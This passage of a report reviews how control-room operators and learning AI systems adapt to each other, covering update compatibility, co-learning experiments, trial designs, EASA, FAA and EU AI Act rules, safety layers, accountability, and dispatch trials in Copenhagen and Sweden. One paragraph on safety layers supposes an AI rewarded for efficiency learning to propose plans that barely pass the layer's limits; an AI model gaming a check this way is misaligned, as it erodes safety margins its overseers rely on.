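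The payments in an experiment by Bansal and colleagues help show what those 12 errors could cost. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a correct answer from the AI, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing if they had the answer worked out without the AI. With these payments, a player who knows exactly where the AI is reliable would earn the following amounts per 100 cases.

| | Answers accepted | Earnings |
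|---|---|---|
| **Old model** | 80 right | $3.20 |
| **New model, old habits** | 68 right, 12 wrong | $0.80 |
| **New model, after relearning** | 85 right | $3.40 |

The better model cuts earnings by three quarters until the player adapts. After that, the player earns only 20 cents more per 100 cases than with the old model. A player who keeps the old habits for 100 cases loses $2.40 and needs another 1,200 cases to recover the loss.

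In the experiment, online workers judged whether 150 objects were defective. The correct answers were random, so workers could not learn to judge the objects themselves, but they could learn which ones the AI got wrong, such as blue squares. Halfway through, the AI's accuracy rose from 80% to 85% for some workers. These workers did better after the update if it introduced no new errors. If it introduced new errors, they did worse than workers whose AI had stayed at 80%.

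The game was much simpler than a control room, and players saw the result of their choice after every object. Operators often get slower and less clear feedback, so they might take longer to notice that the AI has started making different errors. But they know the task, so they could catch some errors they haven't seen before.

Ordinary retraining does little to prevent this problem. Bansal and colleagues trained models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The new models were more accurate, but they got 24% to 60% of the old models' correct cases wrong (compatibility scores of 0.76 to 0.40). A routine monthly update adds far less data and would probably change the model less.

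Developers can make updates more compatible by penalising new errors during training. If *L* is the usual penalty for a wrong prediction, the new penalty is

$$L_c=L+\lambda\,\mathbf{1}[\text{old model was right}]\,L$$

With λ set to 1, an error counts double if the old model got that case right. Raising λ improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy at first, but further increases reduced accuracy more. A developer can therefore often avoid some, but not all, of the new errors without losing much accuracy.

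The score treats all operators alike, although a new error does the most harm to someone who trusted the AI in that case. In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) fitted the training penalty to individual users. This improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by about 20% on average, and by up to 300% for some users. In a control room, however, a separate model for each operator could cause confusion at shift changes.

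### Experiments in co-learning

Researchers at the Dutch research organisation TNO and Delft University of Technology have studied co-learning in a series of simulated rescues. In *Becoming Team Members*, a person and a virtual robot had to free an earthquake victim from a pile of rocks. The robot could lift or break large rocks but could not predict how the others would fall, while the person could foresee a collapse but move only small rocks. The robot used reinforcement learning during the task, so both partners were learning at the same time.

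The study had 24 participants, according to Kumar and colleagues. The researchers identified recurring patterns in how the partners adjusted to each other, and their results suggest that the robot learned better when the person adapted more. The study did not cover the second stage of co-learning, in which partners discuss what they have learned.

*Design patterns for human-AI co-learning* (Schoonderwoerd, van Zoelen and colleagues, 2022) tested that second stage with a robot that a researcher secretly controlled from another room. Participants and the robot searched buildings for victims. When a second earthquake struck, the robot failed to recheck the damaged buildings. Half of the participants then read the robot's explanation of its behavior and, after that, wrote an if-then rule to correct it. Everyone completed a second rescue, in which the robot behaved correctly whether or not the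 participant had taught it.

The analysis covered 31 of the 35 participants. After the second rescue, all 16 who had done the exercises could explain the robot's behaviour after an earthquake, compared with 6 of the other 15. But the exercises did not improve the team's performance or make the collaboration feel smoother. Nine people in the exercise group said the robot had improved, compared with two in the other group, although the robot had changed in the same way for both. Operators' impressions are therefore weak evidence of how much an AI has learned.

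van den Bosch and colleagues followed this with a study of 45 people and a more interactive task. The participant and the robot each lacked some of the knowledge they needed. The robot did not know that mud would slow it down, for example, and the participant did not know that the robot took shelter just before an earthquake. One group had to learn from the robot's behaviour alone. The other could also exchange explanations and instructions with it, and received prompts to reflect.

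| | Behaviour alone | Explanations and prompts |
|---|---|---|
| **Could tell when an earthquake was coming** | 8 of 22 | 18 of 23 |
| **Knew where to shelter** | 9 of 22 | 20 of 23 |
| **Mental effort, on a 20-point scale** | 6.6 | 9.7 |

The second group also suffered fewer earthquake hits, but no other measure of team performance differed significantly. The researchers suggest that the benefits might outweigh the extra effort over a longer period, which the experiment was too short to test. The robot's learning was also programmed in advance, so both this study and the one by Schoonderwoerd and colleagues show how people learn about a changing partner, but they cannot show whether two real learners would settle into good or bad habits.

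The wider literature has similar gaps. Kumar and colleagues reviewed 77 papers published before January 2024, with samples of 1 to 200 people. Fifteen had fewer than ten participants, and 23 reported no participants, some because they were purely theoretical. Most experiments were in laboratories, and authors were often unclear about what they meant by measures such as accuracy. The topics range from simulated restaurants to prosthetic limbs and air cargo, but no study was in a grid, rail or air traffic control room.

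### Measuring change over time

A short experiment can measure the immediate effect of giving people an AI, but co-learning happens later. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* distinguishes the skilling effect, which concerns unaided performance, from three other effects. In a hypothetical test in month six, four groups of equally qualified operators judge the same kinds of cases. Those who have never had the AI get 80% right, and those using it for the first time get 88%. Those who have used it throughout get 85%, and those who have just lost it after five months get 77%.

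| Effect | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Immediate** | First use, compared with never having had the AI | +8 points |
| **Habituation** | Use throughout, compared with first use | −3 points |
| **Global** | Use throughout, compared with never having had the AI | +5 points |
| **Skilling** | AI just removed, compared with never having had it | −3 points |

A one-session test would show the eight-point gain but miss the rest. It could also underestimate an AI that confuses people at first but helps them once they have learned how it behaves. Of the 274 randomised trials of AI assistance reviewed in the paper, only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over time.

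Some longer trials have a different problem because they show the AI's advice on only a random selection of each person's decisions. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and constant use would make operators 20 percentage points more likely to agree with it than they were at first. Suppose also that operators who see its advice half the time develop half of that habit, or ten points. Each extra point of agreement corrects 0.9 points of wrong answers and introduces 0.1 points of new errors, a net gain of 0.8. The trial would miss ten points of agreement, and so understate the benefit of constant use by eight points. The unaided decisions are also a flawed comparison, because they come from people who already know the AI.

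The paper proposes a *stepped double wedge* design, which randomly assigns people to different schedules. Some people have the AI throughout, some never have it, some gain it at staggered times, and some start with it and lose it at staggered times. In every period after the first, the trial includes people who have just gained the AI, people who have just lost it, and people whose access has not changed, which is enough to estimate all four effects.

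With five periods, the design needs ten schedules and so at least ten people, but a reliable estimate takes many more. In simulations where people grew more inclined to agree with the AI, the design needed at least 175 people to estimate the global effect better than randomising each decision did. When this tendency was weak, it needed about 3,700. A control room with 40 operators would therefore have to join a larger trial. Operators also influence their colleagues, so researchers may need to assign whole control rooms to each schedule.

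The design assumes that the AI stays fixed, and the paper leaves co-adaptation to future work. One way to extend it would be to keep a copy of the original AI and test both versions with two groups of equally skilled operators, one new to the AI and one with six months' experience of it. The results might look like this:

| Accuracy | Original AI | AI after six months |
|---|---|---|
| **Operators new to the AI** | 84% | 87% |
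| **Operators who have worked with it** | 85% | 93% |

The AI's learning adds three points for newcomers, and the operators' learning adds one point with the original AI. If these gains simply added up, experienced operators with the updated AI would reach 88%. They reach 93%, so the other five points come from the operators and the AI learning to fit each other. A result below 88% would suggest that their changes had interfered with each other. Chance can easily produce a difference of this size, so the test would need at least 700 decisions in each of the four groups.

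### A controlled update cycle

That comparison and the compatibility score both require distinct versions of the AI, which is a good reason to update it in controlled steps.

The cycle starts with a model that stays frozen during every shift, so all operators work with the same AI. The control room records their decisions, their reasons and, where possible, the answers they gave before seeing the AI's advice. Developers then check these records, perhaps once a month, and train a new version on them, using measured or simulated outcomes wherever they can.

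The developers then run regression tests, which compare the old and new versions on familiar cases. They should calculate compatibility separately for each type of case. In the example with a score of 0.85, suppose the old model got 16 maintenance cases and 64 routine cases right. If the new model gets ten of those maintenance cases and two of the routine ones wrong, its compatibility score is 0.97 on routine work but only 0.38 on maintenance. Developers who looked only at the overall score would miss a serious problem for anyone who relies on the AI during maintenance. The tests should also include rare emergencies, even if the month's records contain none.

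If the new version passes, operators need a briefing before it goes live. Trying a few cases in a simulator where the advice has changed would be more useful to them than a list of technical changes. People tend to fill gaps in their understanding with guesses. One participant in the study by van den Bosch and colleagues saw the robot cross mud and concluded that only robots were allowed to cross it.

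The control room also keeps the old version so that it can roll back if the new one performs badly, but rolling back is also an update. In the same example, the old model is right on 68 of the 85 cases that the new model gets right, a compatibility score of 0.80, so an operator who has adjusted to the new version would face 17 unfamiliar errors. It is therefore best to decide on a rollback early, using limits set before the release, and to brief operators again.

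The main drawback of this cycle is slower learning. Suppose a new solar park causes the AI to give bad advice three times a week. With monthly updates and a week of testing, operators might correct the same mistake about 15 times before the AI improves. They may find this irritating and start to ignore good advice as well. The AI also cannot adjust to one operator's preferences during a shift, or learn from the first hours of an unusual storm while it is still going on.

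Operators and developers can recover some of this adaptability without retraining. A frozen model still responds to live measurements, and operators can change its settings or give it fewer tasks. For an urgent problem, developers could add a temporary rule, such as one excluding plans that rely on the new solar park's forecast, much as participants did in the exercise by Schoonderwoerd and colleagues. The rule also needs testing, but operators can read it and know exactly what has changed. If changes to the network make the AI's advice unreliable, the control room may have to switch the AI off until the next version is ready. Operators will then need the skills they have kept up for working without it.

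## Approval, oversight and responsibility

Giving an AI more authority and letting it learn in service cause different problems for a regulator. An AI that operates breakers can do more harm than one that only recommends switching, even if both use the same model. The regulator therefore needs stronger evidence that the AI works, and a clear account of what the operator can still prevent. An AI that learns in service keeps changing after the regulator has examined it, so the evidence gradually goes out of date.

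### Why approval favours a frozen model

Suppose a grid AI makes a dangerous error in a share *p* of cases. The chance that *n* independent test cases contain no such error is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For testers to be 95% confident that the error rate is below *p*, this chance must be at most 5%, which gives

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

To rule out a rate of one dangerous error in 10,000 cases, testers need about 30,000 cases with no dangerous errors. A control room that logs 5,000 decisions a year would take six years to collect them. A simulator can supply them much faster, but only from situations its designers thought to include. Testers also can't assume the results hold for a retrained model, so a control room that updated its AI every month would never complete such a test on live decisions.

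*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), a paper on certifying neural networks for aviation, notes that no finite set of tests can show that a network is correct for every input. Formal verification can partly fill this gap by proving that a network has a certain property for every input in a given range. For example, researchers used the solver Reluplex to check early networks for the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu against ten required properties. But each proof applies to only one set of parameters, so developers have to repeat it after retraining.

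### Learning assurance in aviation

Developers of conventional aviation software show that it is safe by tracing each part of the design to a requirement, but they cannot do this for the thousands of weights in a neural network. EASA therefore proposed *learning assurance* in its 2024 concept paper, which means planned work to find and correct errors in the learning process. The developer has to show that the trained model meets its requirements, performs well on data it has not seen, and copes with unusual conditions.

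The developer of an airspace-sector assistant would first define the conditions it must handle, such as traffic levels, weather and staffing. EASA calls these the operational design domain. The developer would then set requirements for the data, including its origin, its accuracy, how well it represents those conditions, and how independent the test data is from the training data. After training and testing the model, the developer would test the software that runs it in service. The finished system must also detect inputs outside its domain and record data for monitoring and accident investigations.

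EASA also limited how critical an AI component could be. European air traffic software has an assurance level from 1 (strictest) to 4, depending on the harm a failure could cause, and aircraft components have similar levels from A downwards. EASA said it would at first accept supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, only at levels 3 and 4 for air traffic and level C or below for aircraft. It would accept unsupervised learning, in which the examples have no known answers, only at level 4 for air traffic and level D for aircraft.

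These limits depend on how much harm a failure could do, so an AI that only advises is not automatically exempt. A controller may miss a conflict between two aircraft, for example, if the AI's display hides it. EASA also refused to lower the assurance level of parts within an AI component. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that the June 2026 draft of the next issue would relax this approach. If an AI demonstrably made operations safer overall, its required level could fall by one, but never for the most catastrophic failures.

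The 2024 paper left detailed guidance on reinforcement learning for later, although many of the grid and railway agents described earlier depend on it. In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning to follow. The June 2026 draft, Proposed Issue 03, adds reinforcement learning. As guidance, it does not itself create binding rules.

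Under EASA's 2024 paper, applicants must also assess the risk that users will lose skills, provide training to retain those skills, and test whether users remain proficient. EASA expects stricter measures for 2B systems, where the user and AI collaborate, than for 2A systems.

### Learned and learning AI

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes "learned" AI, which is frozen before use, from "learning" AI, which continues to learn in service. In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the agency expects existing regulations to be adequate for learned AI, although developers will need new methods to show that they comply. Developers may collect operational data to train an improved version, but each version must go through safety assurance, which limits how often they can update.

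AI that keeps learning during use changes too often for anyone to approve each version. In its AI roadmap, the FAA therefore wants assurance to cover the learning process itself, and treats how to do this as a research question. It suggests that new regulations may be needed, for example to require active monitoring or recurrent certification. The roadmap concerns aircraft, but the FAA's *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications* finds a similar gap for the airspace system, where traditional software assurance does not cover learning from data.

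EASA is less explicit. Its 2024 paper recommends strict version control, so that only tested and approved models enter service, and monitoring for changes in the environment that make a model less accurate. The controlled update cycle fits this approach, but a model that updates itself during a shift does not. EASA's announcements of NPA 2025-07 and Proposed Issue 03 describe no approval route for such a model. The addition of reinforcement learning does not provide one, because developers can train a policy in a simulator and freeze it before use.

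*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes "continuous assurance cases" to replace one-off approval. An assurance case links each safety claim to its evidence and assumptions, and operating data can strengthen or overturn the claim. For example, a grid company might claim that its AI's plans keep every line within its limits as long as wind forecast errors stay within 8%. If a storm produced errors of 12%, the company could no longer rely on that claim and might restrict the AI to giving advice. This is a research agenda, and regulators would still have to decide how much change to accept without a new review.

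### When the EU AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies across sectors, and its main safety duties concern "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists AI used as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. This list covers power grid control rooms but not railways or air traffic. Emergency call centres have a separate entry, which covers AI that classifies emergency calls or prioritises the dispatch of ambulances, police or firefighters, whether or not the AI is a safety component.

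*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amendment adopted in July 2026, narrows the meaning of "safety component". According to its recitals, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, but not if the provider intends it solely to assist users, improve performance or make a service more efficient.

A grid adviser could fall on either side of this line. A company has a good argument that its switching tool is not a safety component if it offers the tool only to reduce redispatch costs, but a much weaker one if it offers the same tool to prevent overloads that could damage equipment. The test does not depend directly on how much authority the AI has, so an AI that warns operators about dangerous overloads could be high-risk, while one that operates breakers only to save money might not be. The second AI could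 still cause a blackout, so a control room has good reason to assess the possible harm separately from the legal category.

A system listed in Annex III can still be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only improves the result of work a person has already completed. An AI that comments on an operator's finished plan might qualify. The provider must document why the exemption applies, and authorities can ask to see the assessment.

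Sector-specific laws govern railways and aviation, and they must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026) includes such a provision for aviation. Chemical plants are not on the Annex III list, but machinery law may cover an AI that serves as a safety component in their machinery, and that law will gain its own AI requirements.

The amendment also postponed the high-risk duties. According to the National Law Review, it entered into force on July 27, 2026, and moved the date for Annex III systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the same new date. The law firm VdA gives August 2, 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products.

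| Control room | When AI is covered | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Power grid** | If it is a safety component in electricity supply | Duties apply from December 2, 2027 |
| **Emergency calls** | If it classifies calls or sets dispatch priorities | Duties apply from December 2, 2027 |
| **Railway** | If it is a safety component under railway law | Depends on new rules under railway law |
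| **Air traffic** | If it is a safety component under aviation law | EASA is developing detailed rules |

In the meantime, the amendment lets member states allow real-world tests in sectors such as rail if they adopt a framework with safeguards. EASA's June 2026 draft would also let developers gather evidence in "shadow operations", in which an AI works on live data but nobody carries out its decisions.

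### Oversight and learning under the Act

The Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it safely. They must also be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The company that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

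A two-minute veto window may technically satisfy these rules, but it does little for effective oversight if the operator needs six minutes. The nursing experiment by Morey and colleagues suggests that awareness of automation bias may not help much either. Testing how often operators catch the AI's mistakes under realistic deadlines would give a provider better evidence of effective oversight.

The Act permits high-risk AI to learn in service, but providers must eliminate or reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, quotes a related duty to examine data for harmful biases, especially where a system's outputs affect its future inputs. Developers created such a loop when they trained the line-loading forecast on operators' corrections, which made the forecast keep climbing. Checking the training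 data alone could miss the cause, because part of the loop ran through the operators' habits.

A substantial modification normally requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. For systems that continue to learn, changes do not count as substantial if the provider defined them in advance and documented them in the original assessment. For example, a grid adviser might learn how many switching actions an operator would accept to avoid an hour of overload. The provider might allow this number to move between 1.5 and 4, and require every update to pass the same safety tests. A change from 2 to 2.7, as in the earlier preference-learning example, would then fall within the plan, but giving the adviser the power to operate breakers would not.

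This provision gives co-learning a clearer legal route than the FAA's roadmap or EASA's 2024 paper. It also leaves much of the judgement to the provider, because providers of grid systems listed in Annex III assess their own conformity without an outside body. A plan that limits only the AI's settings could still permit an update that disrupts operators' habits. The provider could prevent this by also setting a minimum compatibility score for each type of case, although the Act does not specifically require one.

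### An independent safety layer

A safety layer blocks dangerous actions whoever proposes them, so the AI does not have to be perfect. In railway signalling, for example, a signal lets a train proceed only after equipment called an interlocking has checked that the switches are locked in the right position, the track is clear, and no conflicting route is in use. The interlocking rejects any route request that fails these checks, whether it comes from a dispatcher or an AI.

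The other domains have weaker layers, and none of the three prevents every kind of harm.

| | What the layer does | What it can stop | What it does not stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Railway signalling** | Refuses conflicting routes | Collisions between trains | Long delays, or danger to a track crew that the system cannot detect |
| **Grid protection** | Disconnects overloaded lines | Damage to those lines | Overloads on other lines, or a blackout |
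| **Airborne collision avoidance** | Tells pilots to climb or descend | Many mid-air collisions | Overloaded sectors, or aircraft that come too close before it acts |

Signalling also has to allow exceptions, such as when a signal fails and trains must still move. In February 2016, a dispatcher near Bad Aibling in Germany used a special signal to send a train past a signal that was correctly at stop. Two passenger trains collided head-on, and 12 people died. If an AI could use the same override, the interlocking would no longer protect trains from the AI's mistakes. Designers can deny the AI this override, but operators will still need to handle these exceptions well.

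A grid company could add a stricter layer that simulates each proposed switching action and blocks those that break a limit, but the rule must account for lines that are already overloaded. Suppose a line is at 112% of its limit and the best available action would reduce it to 104%. Blocking every action that leaves an overload would prevent this improvement, so the rule could instead block only actions that make the worst overload worse. Neither rule would relieve the line if the AI did nothing, because the layer can only block actions.

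The layer must also be independent of the AI. Suppose the AI proposes a dangerous action once in 1,000 decisions, and the layer misses one dangerous action in 1,000. If their failures are independent, a dangerous action gets through once in a million decisions. Now suppose that one in 100 of the AI's dangerous proposals results from a wrong breaker position in a database that the layer also uses, and that the layer misses all of these. The chance that a dangerous action gets through becomes

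$$0.001\times(0.01\times1+0.99\times0.001)\approx0.000011$$

This is about 11 in a million. The shared database makes the system 11 times as dangerous, although it accounts for only 1% of the AI's dangerous proposals.

Safety layers are becoming more complex. The FAA notes that ACAS X, the newer family of collision-avoidance systems, uses risk models developed through machine learning instead of the scenario-based design of TCAS. A layer that is frozen after training may still be easier to verify than the AI it supervises, especially if its task is much narrower.

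A frozen layer is also the most promising way to make in-service learning acceptable, because it can keep the same limits while the AI changes. But if developers reward the AI only for efficiency and use the layer to enforce safety, the AI may learn to propose plans that barely pass. A plan that loads a power line to 99.9% of its limit would pass but leave almost no room for forecast error. Developers would need to build a margin into the limits and treat a rise in blocked or borderline proposals as a reason to review the AI.

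### Who answers for a decision

Most of the harms that pass through a safety layer depend on someone's judgement, so the question is who is responsible for them. In its 2024 paper, EASA holds the user accountable for the operation at Levels 1 and 2, which it considers unchanged from current practice. It leaves the transfer of accountability to later guidance on Level 3, although the user has already given up some decisions at Level 2B.

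The FAA places more responsibility on the designer. Its roadmap states that when automation takes over work from a human operator, responsibility for that work shifts to the system's designer. The designer must specify which responsibilities remain with people. The FAA also rejects descriptions of AI as a copilot or crew member, partly because they make it less clear who is responsible. The two positions are compatible, since a designer can be responsible for whether the system meets its requirements while a controller is responsible for the traffic. They are harder to reconcile when an AI makes a bad decision within its authority and the controller has only seconds to object.

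Whether it is fair to hold an operator accountable for letting a bad action through depends partly on whether they had time to check it. In the earlier redispatch example, the operator had too little time, so a failure to object would not show carelessness. For the switching action, the operator had 17 minutes and checking the proposal took six, so it would be fairer to hold them accountable. But if three such proposals had arrived together, checking them all would have taken 18 minutes, one more than the operator had.

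Critics argue that formal oversight can protect everyone except the operator. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares operators to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. They take the blame for failures in systems they had only limited control over, and this protects the technology and its makers. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where an indicator light led control-room staff to believe an open valve had closed.

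In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviews 41 such policies and concludes that people often cannot do the oversight expected of them, and that the policies can make flawed systems seem acceptable. He wants institutions to show that oversight works before they rely on it. Many government decisions allow more time than a control room does, so his objection may be even stronger for an operator facing an overload.

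There is still a case for keeping the operator accountable, because someone must be in charge during an emergency, and operators with no responsibility for the AI's actions would have less reason to question them. Accountability can also mean a duty to explain what happened, without punishment. EU aviation law already has a "just culture" principle, under which front-line staff should not be punished for decisions that match their training and experience, unless they were grossly negligent or deliberately broke the rules.

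EASA now partly agrees with its critics. In a September 2026 conference paper, it acknowledges that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask whether the human role is realistic in abnormal operations, and who remains responsible when automation is advanced. Authorities could usefully ask the second question about 2B systems too.

A fairer division would hold operators accountable for decisions they had the time, information and authority to make. Managers would answer for choosing management by exception, setting staffing levels and deciding how many alarms one person handles, and the developer would answer for known faults and misleading displays. Courts have sometimes convicted people other than the operator. After the Überlingen collision, a Swiss court convicted four employees, including managers, from Skyguide, the company that ran the Zurich control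 centre. After the Bad Aibling collision, however, a German court convicted the dispatcher, who had been playing a game on his phone.

To distinguish such cases when an AI is involved, investigators need to know not only that the operator did not object, but also when the proposal appeared, what evidence was on the screen, what else the operator was handling, and who decided that the AI could act without an answer from the operator.

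## What working control rooms have shown

An AI can do well in a simulator and still be of little use in a control room, because the staff ignore it, already know what it tells them, or have no time to read it. How closely a test resembles real work therefore matters. A simulation puts nobody at risk, and a shadow trial runs the AI on live data, but nobody acts on its decisions. In a pilot, operators use the AI in real work for a limited period, and in routine use it is part of the job. The strongest evidence comes from emergency dispatch, where researchers have run randomised trials on real calls.

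### Cardiac-arrest alerts in Copenhagen

When someone's heart stops outside a hospital, the call-taker has to recognise this from the caller's description and then talk the caller through chest compressions. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested an AI that monitors calls to Copenhagen's emergency medical service. Every second, it estimates the probability of a cardiac arrest from the conversation so far, and it shows an alert on the call-taker's screen once that probability passes a threshold. The call-taker, a nurse or paramedic, can ignore the alert or immediately send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor on board. The model was not updated during the test.

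On its own, the AI recognised more cardiac arrests than the call-takers did, but it also raised many more false alarms. The comparison covered 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 concerned a cardiac arrest.

| | Call-takers | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Cardiac arrests recognised** | 77.5% | 85.0% |
| **Other calls correctly cleared** | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| **Suspected arrests that were real** | 55.8% | 17.8% |

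The trial ran from September 2018 to December 2019. Whenever the AI detected a possible arrest, the computer randomly showed or suppressed the alert. The analysis covered 654 confirmed arrests. Call-takers recognised 296 of 318 (93.1%) with the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Recognition took about 1.7 minutes on average in both groups. Call-takers began instructions for chest compressions in 65% of cases with the alert and 62% without.

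Part of the explanation is that the trial included only calls that the AI had flagged, and call-takers could recognise most of those arrests unaided. Even if they had obeyed every alert, recognition would have risen by only 9.5 percentage points, but Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10. By a standard approximation, the observed difference of 2.6 points is compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 7.

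Call-takers also disregarded many alerts. In the earlier formula for team accuracy, *r*<sub>+</sub> is how often a wrong operator adopts a right answer from the AI. Without alerts, call-takers missed 9.5% of the arrests that the AI had recognised, and with alerts they missed 6.9%, so

$$r_+\approx\frac{9.5-6.9}{9.5}\approx0.27$$

The alerts therefore changed the outcome in roughly a quarter of the cases where they could have helped, though the true share could be zero. In 22 cases the call-taker never recognised the arrest, although the AI had flagged it. If call-takers had acted on every alert immediately, they would also have recognised the other arrests about 20 seconds sooner.

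Their reluctance is understandable, since 82% of the alerts assigned to the intervention group were false. But following them would have added fewer full responses than this suggests, because about two thirds of the calls behind false alerts received the full cardiac-arrest response anyway. Blomberg and colleagues estimate that following every alert in both groups would have caught 54 more arrests, required 1,519 more full responses, and raised the number of ambulances sent by 2.7%. That is about 28 extra full responses for each extra arrest caught. Whether the extra arrests caught justify the extra responses depends on how many ambulances are free, which a call-taker can hardly work out in the middle of a call. Managers would do better to settle the question in advance, when they choose the alert threshold.

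The researchers excluded false alerts after randomisation, so the trial cannot show how often these misled call-takers. It also did not measure learning. The same people handled calls with and without alerts, and Blomberg and colleagues acknowledge that experience with the AI may have improved the call-takers' unaided recognition, which would have narrowed the difference between the groups. They also wish they had trained the call-takers more. The servers were too small, so the AI failed to process a quarter of all calls.

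*Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reviews two later retrospective studies of such a system in service. In one, from Sweden, the AI recognised 86% of cardiac arrests and took a median of 72 seconds, compared with 94 for the dispatchers. The other found that the AI tended to miss arrests when callers described misleading symptoms, reported normal breathing or faced a language barrier. These could mislead a call-taker too, so the AI and call-takers probably miss some of the same arrests.

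### Choosing between waiting patients in Sweden

A newer trial, reported in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026), had a better result. It ran at two Swedish dispatch centres between February 2021 and December 2024. When at least two low-priority patients were waiting and one ambulance became available, the ambulance dispatcher selected the patients on the screen and pressed a button. In a randomly chosen half of these situations, the screen then marked the patient the AI rated most at risk and showed whether the AI's confidence was high or low. The dispatcher conferred with the nurses who had taken the calls, then decided which patient would get the ambulance.

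The researchers judged each decision by the National Early Warning Score, which summarises vital signs such as pulse and temperature. They counted a decision as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient with the highest score, or to one tied for it.

| Who chose the patient | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| **Random choice** | 55.7% |
| **Dispatcher without the AI** | 62.5% |
| **Dispatcher with the AI** | 68.3% |
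| **AI alone (estimate)** | 72.2% |

The AI helped dispatchers, but the pair did worse than the AI would have done alone. Dispatchers followed its advice in 80.9% of situations. When they departed from it, they were right about 20 percentage points less often than the AI would have been, which lowered overall accuracy by about four points. The researchers estimated the AI's performance alone in an analysis they added afterwards. The estimate somewhat overstates how well the AI would do, because dispatchers had removed situations in which distance, cold weather or some other non-clinical factor should decide.

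Dispatchers followed the AI's first choice almost equally often when its confidence was high (81.7%) and when it was low (80.3%). The confidence indicator should have helped them choose when to disagree, because the first choice was correct in 78.5% of high-confidence situations but only 67.4% of low-confidence ones. The researchers estimated that letting the AI decide the high-confidence situations and dispatchers the rest would give 71.8% accuracy, no better than following the AI throughout.

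The median time from button press to ambulance dispatch was 96 seconds with the AI and 202 seconds without it. The researchers had not planned this comparison.

The main result only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.047), and Spangler and colleagues found that changing the random numbers used to estimate missing vital signs could make it significant or not. They stopped the trial at 1,245 situations instead of the planned 1,500 so that it could go into a doctoral thesis. Dispatchers could see whether they had received advice, and some may have repeated a request to get it. Lee and colleagues rate the trial as having a high risk of bias, and the Copenhagen trial as raising some concerns.

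Swedish dispatchers followed the AI's advice far more readily than Copenhagen's call-takers did. The Swedish dispatchers had asked for the advice when they needed it, and following it meant choosing between patients, which did not require an extra ambulance. In Copenhagen, the alert appeared during a call and was usually wrong. The trials differ in too many other ways to show that these differences explain the gap.

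The Swedish researchers also tested whether dispatchers learned from the AI, which few studies do. If they had learned, their decisions without its advice should have improved over the months. The estimated odds of a correct decision did not change (monthly odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.01). This does not rule out learning, because small monthly changes add up. Over a year, the interval allows accuracy that started at 62.5% to have fallen to about 57% or risen to about 65%. Staff turnover could also hide learning by individuals, and the researchers had no measure of dispatchers' skill before the AI was introduced.

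Developers retrained the AI only twice during the trial, first in December 2021, after monitoring suggested that it might be getting less accurate, and again in June 2024, when the second centre joined. It learned from newer patient records, not from dispatchers' decisions to accept or reject its advice, so this was not co-learning. The model stayed fixed between updates, and the trial shows that a dispatch centre can use such a model for almost four years without a detectable decline in its accuracy.

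These are the only two randomised trials among the 18 studies that Lee and colleagues found from January 2021 to August 2026. Eleven of the others developed models on past data, and none of the eleven tested its model on independent data from elsewhere.

### An examination for AI air traffic controllers

Air traffic research has given AI more control, but only in simulation. Project Bluebird, a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, the UK's main air traffic service, has built a digital twin of the airspace over England. This detailed simulation can replay real traffic, and AI agents direct aircraft in it by themselves. Because the tests are of full AI-based control, they provide little evidence about how an agent would work with a controller.

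*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* describes an examination based on NATS's five-month basic course for trainees, which follows the UK regulator's requirements. Each agent directed traffic in a fictional sector for three half-hour exercises while an instructor watched. A certified assessor then graded it in four areas, and a candidate must be satisfactory in every area to pass. The examination left out radio communication and human factors, such as resilience after a mistake.

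The researchers examined two agents, neither of which updated itself during use. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, and Falcon searches for efficient flight paths with CMA-ES, the algorithm that AI4REALNET uses to design sectors.

| Agent and date | Areas passed | Areas failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Falcon**, January 2025 | Coordination with neighbouring sectors | Safety, planning and controlling |
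| **Hawk**, January 2025 | None | All four |
| **Hawk**, August 2025 | Coordination, planning and controlling | Safety |

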